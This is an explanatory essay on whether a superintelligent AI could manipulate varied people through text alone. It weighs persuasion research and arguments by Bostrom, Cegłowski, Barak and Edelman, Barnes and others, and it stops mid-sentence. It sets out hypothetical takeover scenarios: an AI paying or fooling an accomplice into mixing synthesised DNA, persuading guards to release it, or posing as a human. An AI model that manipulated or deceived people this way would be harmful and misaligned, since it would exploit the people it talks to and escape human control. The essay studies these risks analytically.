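# Could a superintelligent AI manipulate very different people through text alone?

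## The question, its terms and how persuasion is measured

In discussions of artificial intelligence, superpersuasion means persuasion clearly more effective than that of the best human persuaders. It need not work on everyone or for every aim. The idea is usually discussed alongside superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Some people expect such a system to be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Others argue that being far more intelligent gives little control over simpler minds, that people differ too much for one system to persuade them all, or that text is a weak means of persuasion no matter who writes it.

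The dispute matters because an AI without a body can change the physical world only through machines it controls or people who act for it, so its power over the world depends partly on its power over people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter to a system trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation, in his account, includes recruiting human supporters, persuading gatekeepers to release a confined AI, and persuading states and organisations to adopt some course of action. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these abilities, Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The standard for superpersuasion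 is much lower.

Bostrom's system has other ways to get things done. It might hack into robots and automated laboratories, or earn money online to buy services. An AI with a bank account and a network connection may not have to be especially persuasive, but one that can talk only to its operators has to rely mostly on persuasion unless it finds a security hole.

Persuasion could also do harm without an AI takeover. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes argues that highly persuasive systems could help ideologies keep their followers and be passed on unchanged. At the extreme, this might lead to stable authoritarianism or to isolated groups that cannot cooperate. Barnes guesses that this threat is perhaps a tenth as large as the standard one, in which an AI pursues aims its makers never intended.

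### The terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. If a neighbour talks a friend into trying a new bakery, the neighbour is the persuader and the friend is the audience, which can also be a group. Persuasion can happen without intent, so Burtell and Woodside (2023) deliberately leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion in *Artificial Influence*. In one of their cases, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant the chatbot to convince anyone of that.

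Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, against their interests or their considered judgment. A roofer who tells a pensioner that a sound roof will not last the winter is manipulating them. If the tiles really were cracked, showing the pensioner photographs of them would be persuasion without manipulation. (Some philosophers use "persuasion" more narrowly, for influence that involves no manipulation or force.) In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, but they say it always does some harm because it bypasses a person's reasoning, whether or not it also leads to a bad outcome. The two definitions differ on a lie that gets someone to their own surprise party. Akbulut and colleagues would have to count it as manipulation,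 but under the first definition it probably does not qualify, because the guest of honour will soon approve of it.

Threats and bribes are borderline cases of manipulation through text alone. They can be made in text, and some people who argue about superpersuasion have them in mind, but they work because of the harm or reward behind the words. Akbulut and colleagues class the forced removal of someone's options as coercion, which they distinguish from manipulation.

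Sophistication is an audience's ability to follow a message, check it against what they know and allow for the sender's motives. A mechanic listening to a used-car dealer can follow the talk of timing belts, check it against what a worn one costs to replace and allow for the dealer's commission. A first-time buyer may only manage to allow for the commission. Because people can have one of these abilities without the others, it will matter later which one a given study or model concerns.

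A heterogeneous audience consists of people who differ in preferences, prior beliefs, knowledge and style of communication. For example, a head teacher who wants to start lessons an hour later might have to persuade a hall of parents. One works nights, another has read the research on teenage sleep, a third distrusts the school on principle, and a fourth mostly wants a chance to speak.

A text-only channel carries written words without the writer's voice, face or physical presence. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, list four things that persuasion depends on: the communicator (how trustworthy they seem, what they appear to want, what rewards they can offer), the content of the message, the predispositions of the audience, and how long the response lasts. Text preserves most of an argument's content, but the audience can learn less about the communicator.

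### Who the AI has to persuade

The sentence "a superintelligent AI could persuade people to do what it wants" has at least three meanings, and people in the debate switch between them. It can mean that the AI could persuade at least one person, most people, or a particular person it has chosen.

Bostrom retells a takeover scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the AI needs a human accomplice but it doesn't matter who. The AI works out how to build tiny machines from proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order. It then finds someone on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. Bostrom remarks that people all over the world show the skill needed for this last step every day, and that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

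The arithmetic favours the persuader here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one person has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of going along with a request, and that the AI writes to 5,000 people whose responses are independent of one another. The chance that at least one says yes is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 0.993.$$

The chance of persuading one person chosen in advance is still 0.1%. A very low success rate is therefore little reason to doubt that an AI could manipulate someone or other, and a few dramatic cases barely support the other two claims.

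OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the clearest statement of the claim that an AI could manipulate most people. It graded the persuasive ability of OpenAI's models on four levels. At the first, a model's output was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At the second, it matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. At the third, it matched a "country-wide change agent". At the fourth, "Critical", the model could get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. OpenAI described these thresholds as speculative. In a later revision, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

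Barnes defines "highly competent persuasion" by a test. A person from a present-day industrialised society is told that they are about to talk to an AI, that it can fake realistic video, and that it may be lying to them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it above their other sources of information for the next few days. Barnes's AI has a face and a voice, so this is not a test of text alone. The 50% figure is also ambiguous in a way that matters for mixed audiences. It could mean that each person has an even chance of being persuaded on every attempt, in which case an AI that keeps trying will persuade nearly everyone. Or it could mean that half of all people are persuaded every time and the rest never are, in which case persistence gains nothing.

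Persuading a chosen person is a different problem from persuading anyone at all or persuading most people. The forum post *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI would not need a mass following if it could win over the head of a leading AI company, because that company's models write code that runs nearly everywhere and its chat products reach close to a billion people. The post also points to people who have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence, and supposes that smarter models will be able to influence more typical people. That supposition extends the argument from persuading someone towards persuading most people, and it needs its own evidence. The guards of a confined AI are also chosen people, but the AI doesn't choose them, and whoever does presumably considers how hard they are to persuade.

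### What the audience has to do

Persuasion can also have larger or smaller effects. The smallest is a change of opinion, as when a driver comes to dislike a congestion charge less. A larger effect is an act that requires the person to give up money or time, or to risk their reputation. An act against the person's own interests, such as sending their savings to a fraudster, is presumably the hardest to bring about. An act that involves a sacrifice is not necessarily against the person's interests, since someone who gives £50 to charity may be glad of it for years.

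A change in the opinions people state may not reflect a change in what they believe or do. Barnes distinguishes beliefs people truly hold, which strongly inform what they do, from beliefs they profess largely to show which group they belong to. Professed beliefs are probably easier to change, and changing them matters less.

These sizes measure how much resistance the persuader must overcome in the audience, not how much damage results. The accomplice who mixes the vials does a small, odd errand, perhaps for a fee, and in the story it ends the world. OpenAI's "Critical" level combines the widest audience with the hardest outcome. Someone can dismiss persuasion at that level as fantasy and still find the errand plausible.

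### A scale of strength

Another forum post sorts the possibilities into five levels, which make a handy yardstick for what each side affirms or denies.

1. Subhuman: the AI can persuade people of some things, though less well than a reasonably good salesman or somebody they know. The post's author thinks AI has already got this far.
2. Ordinary human: it does about as well as a friend or relative who really wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership.
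3. Charismatic leader: it matches the most persuasive people in history and can give people goals they would never otherwise have had, to the point of devoting their lives to a cause.
4. Hypnotic: it goes well beyond the most persuasive humans, though not without limit. On one version (4a) it does this by working on a great many people at once and fitting its approach to each. On the other (4b) it gets individuals to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible.
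5. Arbitrary behavioural control: it can produce any action the body is capable of. It plays a burst of noise and the listener's arm moves an inch to the left.

The author would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. People who say that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything are committed to at least 4b and, if taken literally, to something close to 5. People who think the best human persuaders are already near the limit will stop at 3. They could still consistently accept 4a, because 4a doesn't require any single conversation to be more persuasive than a gifted demagogue's. Someone who doubts the persuasive power of text may stop at 2.

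A weakness of the scale is that it combines the strength of the effect on each person, the number of people affected and the strangeness of the means into a single measure. It also doesn't specify which people are persuaded. History's charismatic leaders moved some people, in some places, some of the time, so an AI at level 3 might find followers easily and still fail to persuade the one guard it needed. A system can also beat the best humans at a narrow task without ranking high on the scale. An AI that shifts strangers' views on a policy question more than any champion debater does is superpersuasive for that aim, but may be far from able to inspire anyone to give up their life for a cause.

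### How an experiment measures persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a now-common design. Each participant first rated their agreement with a policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a typed conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic (the control group). Afterwards, they rated the stance again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude, in percentage points, between people who talked to a persuader and the control group.

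Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, stubbornness, knowledge and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the conversations or from chance, not from the kind of person who would choose to have them. The control group shows how much answers would have changed anyway, since people answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice, and a pleasant fifteen-minute chat might make anyone more agreeable.

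In an example with invented numbers, 200 people rate the statement "The town should close its high street to cars", and all of them start at 40. Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for closure, while the other half talk to a chatbot about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Control | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points, rather than the full 12, because people who discussed gardening also moved up by 3. This does not mean that the chatbot persuaded 9% of the audience.

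An average also doesn't show how the effect was spread across people. All hundred people in the persuasion group might have ended at 52, just over the midpoint. Or eighty might have ended at 43, just like the gardeners, and the other twenty at 88. Both give an average of 52 and an effect of 9 points, but in the second case the chatbot did nothing to most people and a great deal to a fifth of them. To judge whether one system can persuade very different people, we need to know which of these happened.

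Akbulut and colleagues address part of this by counting flips, meaning people who cross the midpoint of 50 towards the side the AI argued for. They report the results as odds ratios. In another invented example, if 20 of 100 people flip after talking to the AI, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 flip in the control group, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

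A ratio of 1 means no difference from the control group, which in their study read flip cards that also leaned to one side. It would therefore mean that the AI did no better than a slanted leaflet. In the high street example, if a leaflet alone had brought people to 49, the same chatbot with the same result of 52 would show an advantage of 3 points instead of 9. This makes effects from studies with different control groups hard to compare.

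Barnes points out that people's answers right after a persuasion attempt are weak evidence that it worked, because they measure only short-term effects and may not reflect what people believe. Follow-up surveys help with the first problem. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy.

Researchers can go beyond what people say by measuring what they do. In another of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children, so an effect of one percentage point meant an average of one more penny donated per person. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to consult an adviser, and for a commitment of money, by giving up some of a small bonus. The petitions, investment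 funds and food supplements in that study were fictional, as participants learned in a debriefing.

The experiments deliberately keep the stakes low. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in human subjects would be indefensible, and they treat small, apparent harms as an indicator of larger ones. No ethics board will let a chatbot try to talk volunteers out of their savings, so evidence about serious acts against a person's own interests has to come from outside the laboratory.

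## The argument that greater intelligence gives little power over simpler minds

Many accounts of AI takeover assume that a system far cleverer than people could work out what moves them and talk them into helping it. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski disputed this in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his website, Idle Words. In the scenario he criticised, an AI models human emotions and then persuades someone to give it access to factories, make some DNA to order or connect it to the internet. Cegłowski doubted that intelligence gives anyone this sort of influence.

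### The cat, the dog and the child

Cegłowski gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can predict this one's behavior fairly well. But even if he gave up physics to study what motivates cats, he couldn't talk an unwilling cat into the carrier. Cegłowski expects the objection that the example is unfair because Hawking was disabled. He replies that an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to achieve its goals by talking to people.

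Cegłowski adds two more stories, partly for humour. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but his intelligence would not have helped him in a physical struggle. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns mounted on trucks, but the emus scattered and, by his account, won. Both stories are about force, so they have more to do with whether a body would help an AI than with persuasion. The emu story does at least show a whole organisation, rather than one man, failing against simpler creatures.

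The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman briefly express a similar view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Most of their essay concerns long-term strategy, where they think the world is too chaotic for superior intelligence to help much. They are also sceptical about social manipulation, one of the abilities on Bostrom's list, because they think greater intelligence brings diminishing returns there. Their examples are the difficulty of talking a dog out of its bone or a child out of a toy.

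Cegłowski's argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Hawking is vastly more intelligent than his cat, and understands cats well.
2. Nothing he can say will get an unwilling cat into a carrier.
3. An AI without a body would stand to people roughly as Hawking stands to the cat.
4. So an AI could be vastly more intelligent than people and still be unable to talk them into things they don't want to do.

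Barak and Edelman's version needs slightly different premises:

1. An adult is far more intelligent than a dog or a small child.
2. That advantage helps only a little in getting the bone or the toy, and a cleverer adult would hardly do better.
3. Persuading adults is similar in this respect.
4. So beyond some point, extra intelligence adds little to a persuader's power.

This second conclusion is weaker, since returns can diminish for a long time before they become negligible. Testing whether they diminish would also require comparing how persuaders of different intelligence do at getting the same toy from the same child, but the essay describes only one adult failing with one child.

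Barak and Edelman have data on a related question, whether the most intelligent people end up in charge. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) They argue that if leading companies or countries depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, which begins about 3 standard deviations above the mean. Politicians spend much of their working lives persuading people, so if the argument works for leadership, it is probably relevant to persuasion too.

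It has a statistical weakness, which a reader pointed out when the essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Suppose that success in politics depends equally on five unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and that each follows a bell curve. A politician who stands 3 standard deviations above the mean for the five combined will then have an expected intelligence of only

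$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 1.3$$

standard deviations above average, even though in this invented example a cleverer politician always does better, other things being equal. Modest scores among leaders are therefore compatible with large returns to intelligence. They also come from people who all lie within the human range, and nobody knows how far the pattern extends beyond it. In the same discussion, Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

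The essay carried a note that it fitted Barak's views better than Edelman's. Barak has since joined OpenAI's alignment team, and in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) he calls a golden age quite possible but asks how AI might instead go badly wrong. Neither means he has changed his mind about social manipulation, since someone can worry a lot about AI and still think that greater intelligence gives little power over simpler minds.

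### Three ways for a clever persuader to fail

The animal stories run together three different reasons why a persuader might fail with a simpler audience.

A superintelligent AI may be unable to model a mind far simpler than its own. Cegłowski is suspicious of treating intelligence like processor speed, as if anything smart enough could emulate a less intelligent being, however different their minds. If the gap in intelligence is big enough, he says, an AI might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like a cat.

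The audience may not understand what the persuader could say. The cat might climb into the carrier at once if it knew that the vet could cure its toothache, but Hawking has no way to tell it.

Greater intelligence may also give little power because the audience's wants are fixed. A dog wants a bone, and no fact an adult could point out about the bone would make the dog want it less.

An AI that can't model people will make clumsy attempts to persuade them, but these should improve as it learns more about them. If people can't follow its best messages, it has to use simpler ones, which a human might have written just as well. If people's wants are fixed, it could understand them and express itself perfectly and still fail to persuade them.

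Cegłowski's cat is a poor illustration of his point about modelling. Hawking fails even though Cegłowski grants that he can model the cat, so one of the other two problems must be the cause.

### Arguing with a rock

The best-known objection to the dog and bone example came from the same LessWrong discussion, where a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay suggested trying to convince a rock to do something. The attempt would fail, even though the gap in intelligence is wider than with a dog. This failure doesn't show that intelligence is useless for persuasion, because a rock lacks the internal structure that an argument acts on.

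The reader compared this to malware, which is software that makes a computer work against its owner. Malware works by giving the computer instructions it can carry out. The circuit in a dimmer switch carries out no instructions, so even the best hacker can't infect it. In the same way, a philosophical argument doesn't move a dog because the dog can't understand it. The reader accepted that dogs can't follow what people could tell them, but denied that people would be in the same position with a superintelligent AI.

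Other readers dispute the premise that people have little power over dogs. One pointed out that, with years of training, humans get dogs to do all sorts of things. Another made a comparison the essay left out, asking whether a person or a second dog would be better at getting the bone from the first dog. The person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. The same reader had attended workshops on finding the points a disagreement depends on, and noticed that many people struggled because they had to keep several concepts in mind at once. The reader concluded that returns to intelligence in persuasion may well diminish but don't look negligible. One person's impression of some workshops is weak evidence, though it does concern people rather than dogs.

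Someone coaxing a dog also makes very little effort compared with what people can do. They try a few things for a minute or two, then give up or pull the dog. The contrasting case in the rock argument is a company that uses statistics to get more clicks on its advertisements. A fairer test of whether human intelligence can overcome a dog's stubbornness would give a team of researchers a budget, several years and a few thousand similar dogs to practise on. People do put this kind of effort into persuading other people. Persuasion has always taken a lot of skilled labour, and clients would be unlikely to pay for it if more thought didn't help. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a mathematical decision problem to explain why it takes so much work.

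The Australian army made an organised effort against the emus, but the soldiers were trying to shoot them. As far as Cegłowski's story goes, none of the soldiers was trying to find out what an emu wants, so the emus are not a clear counterexample.

Conscience also limits what parents say to their children. In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that separating a dog from a bone or a child from a toy is probably not that hard for someone willing to be completely ruthless with intimidation. The person who made the rock argument suggested telling the child about terrifying monsters in the toy, which would make the child run away screaming and have nightmares for weeks. Parents seldom think of this, because they love the child and have to live with the consequences. People who judge from everyday experience with toddlers therefore underestimate what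 words can do to them. The monster story is manipulation by deception, using only language. Intimidation, like other threats, is a borderline case of manipulation.

All this shows that simpler minds are easier to influence than the analogies suggest, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could manipulate people through text alone. Trainers use biscuits, leads and months of company, and people distract dogs by throwing a ball. Without these, an owner has only tone of voice to influence an untrained dog. An AI with money could offer people similar rewards, but an AI limited to text needs an audience that words can affect, so its success depends on how people differ from dogs.

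### What a shared language changes

The most obvious difference is language. Cats could not describe their experience to Hawking, but people have written an enormous amount about theirs, and AI companies train their systems on it. Barak and Edelman estimate, for a different purpose, that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year (tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes), and that future systems will train on about a trillion. A worker would take about 500,000 years to take in that much (they write 5 million, which looks like a mistake). Much of this text is people complaining, consoling, bargaining and trying to change one another's minds.

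This makes it hard to argue that an AI couldn't model people. Cegłowski noted in 2016 that successful AI came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and he used this against the idea of a machine that redesigns itself. When the data is human writing, this also counts against his worry that the machine's mind would be too alien to understand ours. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide direct evidence. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that they covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

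A defender of Cegłowski could answer that those systems were not superintelligent, and that the difficulty starts only when the gap in intelligence is much wider. I doubt this is enough to defend the claim.

A superintelligent system that had lost its intuitive understanding of ordinary people could keep an older language model to consult. It also wouldn't have to think like a person to predict what people do. A supermarket can learn from its sales records that sweets sell better beside the checkout queue without knowing anything about cravings.

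The claim that people couldn't follow a much smarter persuader holds up a little better, though Barak and Edelman themselves supply the main argument against it. They point out that a computer past a certain threshold of complexity is universal, meaning that it can compute anything any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans passed a similar threshold when they became qualitatively more intelligent than other animals. They add that checking a solution is generally easier than finding it. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. If this is right, people, unlike dogs, are past the threshold and can follow much of what a smarter mind works out, if it explains it to them.

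But some conclusions may have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman give the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. The full justification is a tree of moves too large for anyone to read. An AI giving such advice would have to ask people to take it on trust, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible company board would.

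That limits what an AI can achieve by explaining itself, but people often take advice they can't check, such as a doctor's, so the question is whether they would trust an AI. In the discussion of the essay, Barak argued that people choose leaders largely by how much the leaders seem to share their interests, and that an AI would start from suspicion and have to be much better than a human to get the same position. Kosoy replied that the AI could pose as a human, or work through a human front who gains money and status from the arrangement. Suspicion of a known AI is a real obstacle, but it has little to do with simple minds resisting clever ones, since allowing for a sender's motives is part of being sophisticated.

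Barak and Edelman's essay also offers a better argument for their scepticism than the dog example. They argue that people will face a powerful AI with the help of other AI systems that do limited tasks and have no long-term aims. Applied to persuasion, this would be like giving the cat an adviser as clever as Hawking, who could read the brochure for the carrier and explain the catch. Such advisers would help only people who consulted them, and only if the advisers were reliable. One reader objected that if AI systems in general had aims their makers didn't intend, the ones guarding people might side with the powerful AI.

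The idea that wants are fixed fails in its simple form, because what people do depends on their beliefs as well as their wants. Cegłowski says, while discussing something else, that he can't persuade anyone that pain feels good. He is surely right, but dentists persuade people to accept pain every day by telling them what will happen to the tooth otherwise. The patient wants the same things as before but acts differently because of a new belief. A fraudster can change what people do in the same way, with a false story about the tooth. Nobody can tell a cat such things, so its wants may look more rigid than they are.

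Cegłowski also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine might care only about paper clips, because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. If so, people have complex motivations too, and a persuader who can't appeal to someone's greed can try their vanity or sense of duty. Some wants would probably survive any belief a persuader could plausibly instil. An AI that has to get one particular person to betray their own children may have about as little chance as Hawking has of talking his cat into a carrier. But that is a much narrower claim than the one Cegłowski uses the cat to support.

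### Whether a more capable audience is easier to persuade

The rock argument shows that an audience needs some minimum of structure before words can affect it. A rock is immune to argument, a dog nearly so and a person not at all. But we can't infer from this that the cleverest people are the easiest to persuade, because the argument leaves open how intelligence above that minimum affects persuasion.

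The malware comparison supports the same conclusion. A laptop can catch infections that a dimmer switch can't, but it can also run antivirus software. And if Barak and Edelman are right about universality, every machine above the threshold can run the same programs given enough time and memory, so extra power would expose a machine only to new programs that need more of either than a small machine has.

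Only the first of the three abilities that make up sophistication opens a person to argument. The promise "you can have it back on Tuesday" may mean nothing to a three-year-old. A nine-year-old knows when Tuesday is and may hand the toy over, but can also remember that the same promise was broken last week and suspect that the parent simply wants some quiet. As children grow up, they can be reached by more arguments but also get better at spotting bad ones, and which effect is larger will depend on the child and the argument. We can learn more about this from formal models and experiments than from analogies.

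Cegłowski says that many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart", and he wonders whether something about such minds makes them vulnerable to a kind of religious conversion. This fits poorly with his cat example, which is meant to show that greater intelligence gives little power over simpler minds. If brilliant people are unusually easy to talk into strange ideas, a brilliant AI may be able to manipulate them, including many of the people who build AI.

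Cegłowski recommends refusing to be persuaded, even by an argument one can't refute. He describes himself as incredibly persuadable. He used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He later read an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander recalled believing one crackpot history after another, and each rebuttal in turn, until he noticed that the histories contradicted one another and concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgement of such arguments. Cegłowski similarly argues that if visitors in funny robes make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, a person can still notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and shut the door.

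Shutting the door on the robed visitors is the human behaviour that most resembles the cat's, and it works however clever they are, because it ignores what they say. Someone who does this will also reject strange claims that happen to be true. It also depends on a visible warning sign, such as the robes. A polite email that offers a laboratory technician a normal fee to mix two vials gives them no such warning.

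## The argument that human persuaders are already near the limit

Persuasion may have a ceiling, a level of success that no further intelligence could exceed, and the best human persuaders may already be close to it. Noughts and crosses has such a ceiling. A careful ten-year-old never loses, so a superintelligence playing against one could only draw. If persuasion is similar, an AI could understand people perfectly and still persuade them little better than a good barrister does.

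Human persuaders are not at the limit for every task. In typed conversations about policy, the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed opinions more than human experts did. But moving someone a few points on a survey is relatively easy, and most people who argue for a ceiling have harder tasks in mind, such as getting a stranger to do something important or self-destructive.

### What evolution should have weeded out

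In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to expect few "easy wins" in persuasion. Our ancestors probably did better if they could manipulate other people and resist manipulation. If a simple trick had let any stranger talk people into giving away their food, those who fell for it would have left fewer descendants, so few such tricks should still work. Barnes's conclusion covers only important actions, short interactions and persuaders whom the audience has no reason to trust, so it doesn't establish a general limit on persuasion.

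Barnes finds some support for this argument in history. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, had little success, though Barnes's impression is that it wasn't very well run. People have been able to fake photographs for a long time without doing much harm. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. When studies find that propaganda had an effect, it tends to be small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, although the exposure was often just a few minutes of television a week.

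The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends a related view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people have evolved mental checks, which he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it and consider who is making it. Ignoring everyone would have been dangerous too, because people would have missed warnings about things like poisonous berries. Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than is commonly assumed, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

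But selection could only remove weaknesses that somebody exploited. If a trick was too subtle for any human to find, nobody lost food or children to it, so this process would not have protected people against it. The evolutionary argument may explain why human persuaders find few easy tricks, but it is much weaker evidence about what a far cleverer persuader would find.

Evolved defences can also fail against dangers they didn't evolve for. A hedgehog rolls into a ball, which works against foxes but not against cars. People judge a speaker partly by effort, and when someone spends part of an evening writing 600 words in answer to a stranger's question, that is some evidence of goodwill. A language model produces 600 words in seconds, but the reader may still feel that somebody has taken trouble over them. Many human manipulators also give themselves away by getting bored or losing their temper,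 which a model doesn't do. This doesn't guarantee that people will be easy to manipulate, because they may also distrust machines more readily than they distrust one another.

Barnes's own replies mostly concern time. Human persuaders have very little time with each person, and Barnes thinks a better comparison for an AI may be a charismatic, opinionated spouse, whose influence is probably much larger than a canvasser's. AI companions, tutors and assistants could get that much time with millions of people. They could also practise on paid participants. Barnes calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations after which people report their opinions. The AI also wouldn't have to convince anyone permanently in one conversation, as long as people trusted its advice above other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

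Barnes was still unsure that this would happen soon. Writing when GPT-3 was a current model, Barnes guessed at a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes guessed 30% for a companion with roughly the influence of that spouse, and the same for an assistant that people trust more than their friends. Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up". They also depend partly on timing, so a low number doesn't imply that AI persuasion has a low limit.

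### Noise and the value of skill

In one forum discussion, a sceptic argued that persuasion has a low ceiling because so much besides skill affects social outcomes. Chess has fixed rules, clear results and hardly any luck, so a few players can pull far ahead of everyone else, but a politician's success also depends on the economy, the opponent and the mood of the country. The sceptic pointed out that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, so they may just have been the right people at the right moment. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Among salespeople who meet a fairly low standard, the best are mostly those who find the right customers and make a lot of attempts.

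The Elo rating system from chess gives one way to put numbers on this. If a player is rated *d* points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

In chess, an Elo gap of 2,000 points, roughly that between a beginner and a world champion, gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.99999. If the best persuader alive competed with a novice for undecided voters and won 60% of them, the gap between the two persuaders would be only about 70 points.

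But small advantages add up over repeated contests. The better persuader in this invented example would win a majority of 101 independent contests about 98% of the time. No politician fights 101 elections, so political careers are a poor guide to how much skill matters. An AI could hold that many conversations at once. It could also search for the right customers and make many attempts, which is how the sceptic explains success in sales. So noise does little to protect the public as a whole, though it protects a particular person more, because even the best persuader in the example loses 40% of the voters.

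The sceptic also mentioned that people resist hostile persuasion. Resistance doesn't by itself show that human persuaders are near the limit, because chess players resist as hard as they can and chess still has a very high ceiling. A more important difference between persuasion and chess is that a reader can usually defeat the persuader by ignoring the rest of the message, whereas a chess player who walks away loses the game.

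Another participant agreed with the sceptic about mass persuasion but not about individuals. A message for everybody has to appeal to what people have in common, and there may not be much more to learn about that. An individual leaves a great deal of personal information online and usually has conflicting preferences. A persuader who sees the conflict can appeal to whichever preference suits the purpose. Someone may want both to save money and to look generous, and will respond differently to the same charity appeal depending on which of these it brings to mind. Another objection in the same discussion was that success in almost every field, even at the very top, goes with general intelligence. One reply was that this is only partly true, because the correlation is not very strong and varies by field.

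Academic work gives the sceptic some support on mass persuasion. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of generative AI's role in the 2024 elections, concludes that people have exaggerated the technology's impact. Its reasons include that the intended audience is hard to reach and that using AI to aim political messages at narrow groups has limited benefit. It also argues that voters' social, economic and personal circumstances matter more than anything an AI generates. These findings are about campaigns, where a message competes with thousands of others for a moment of someone's time, unlike in a private conversation that goes on for weeks.

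A more technical version of the argument relies on chaos, the property of some systems that small uncertainties about their present state grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example, and after about ten days a detailed forecast is worse than a guess from historical averages. If errors grow tenfold in a time τ, and a prediction becomes useless once an initial error δ has grown to Δ, the prediction lasts for

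$$T=\tau\log_{10}\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in predicting someone's train of thought grow tenfold every hour. If an AI could measure the person's state of mind a thousand times more accurately than a human could, its predictions would stay accurate for only three hours longer than the human's. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but it is an open question how far this makes people's behaviour unpredictable.

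Even if chaos makes people hard to predict far ahead, a persuader may not need long predictions. A good pinball player can't tell where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in play by watching it and timing the flippers. In a conversation, each reply shows the persuader where the other person now stands, and the persuader can adjust the next message. These corrections stop when the conversation ends, so chaos is a bigger obstacle to an AI that sends a single email and hopes for a particular result next month than to one that talks to the same person every day.

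### Caplan's ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan put the case against the power of words bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had just granted that intelligence can achieve only so much prediction and manipulation. Caplan replied that "words don't work that way" and that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct "10 words that will make me kill myself".

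Few people would disagree with him, but his example has little bearing on whether an AI could find someone to mix the vials. It combines a very short message, a target chosen in advance and about the most extreme act there is.

It is tempting to answer Caplan by counting. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible ten-word strings is

$$(10^4)^{10}=10^{40},$$

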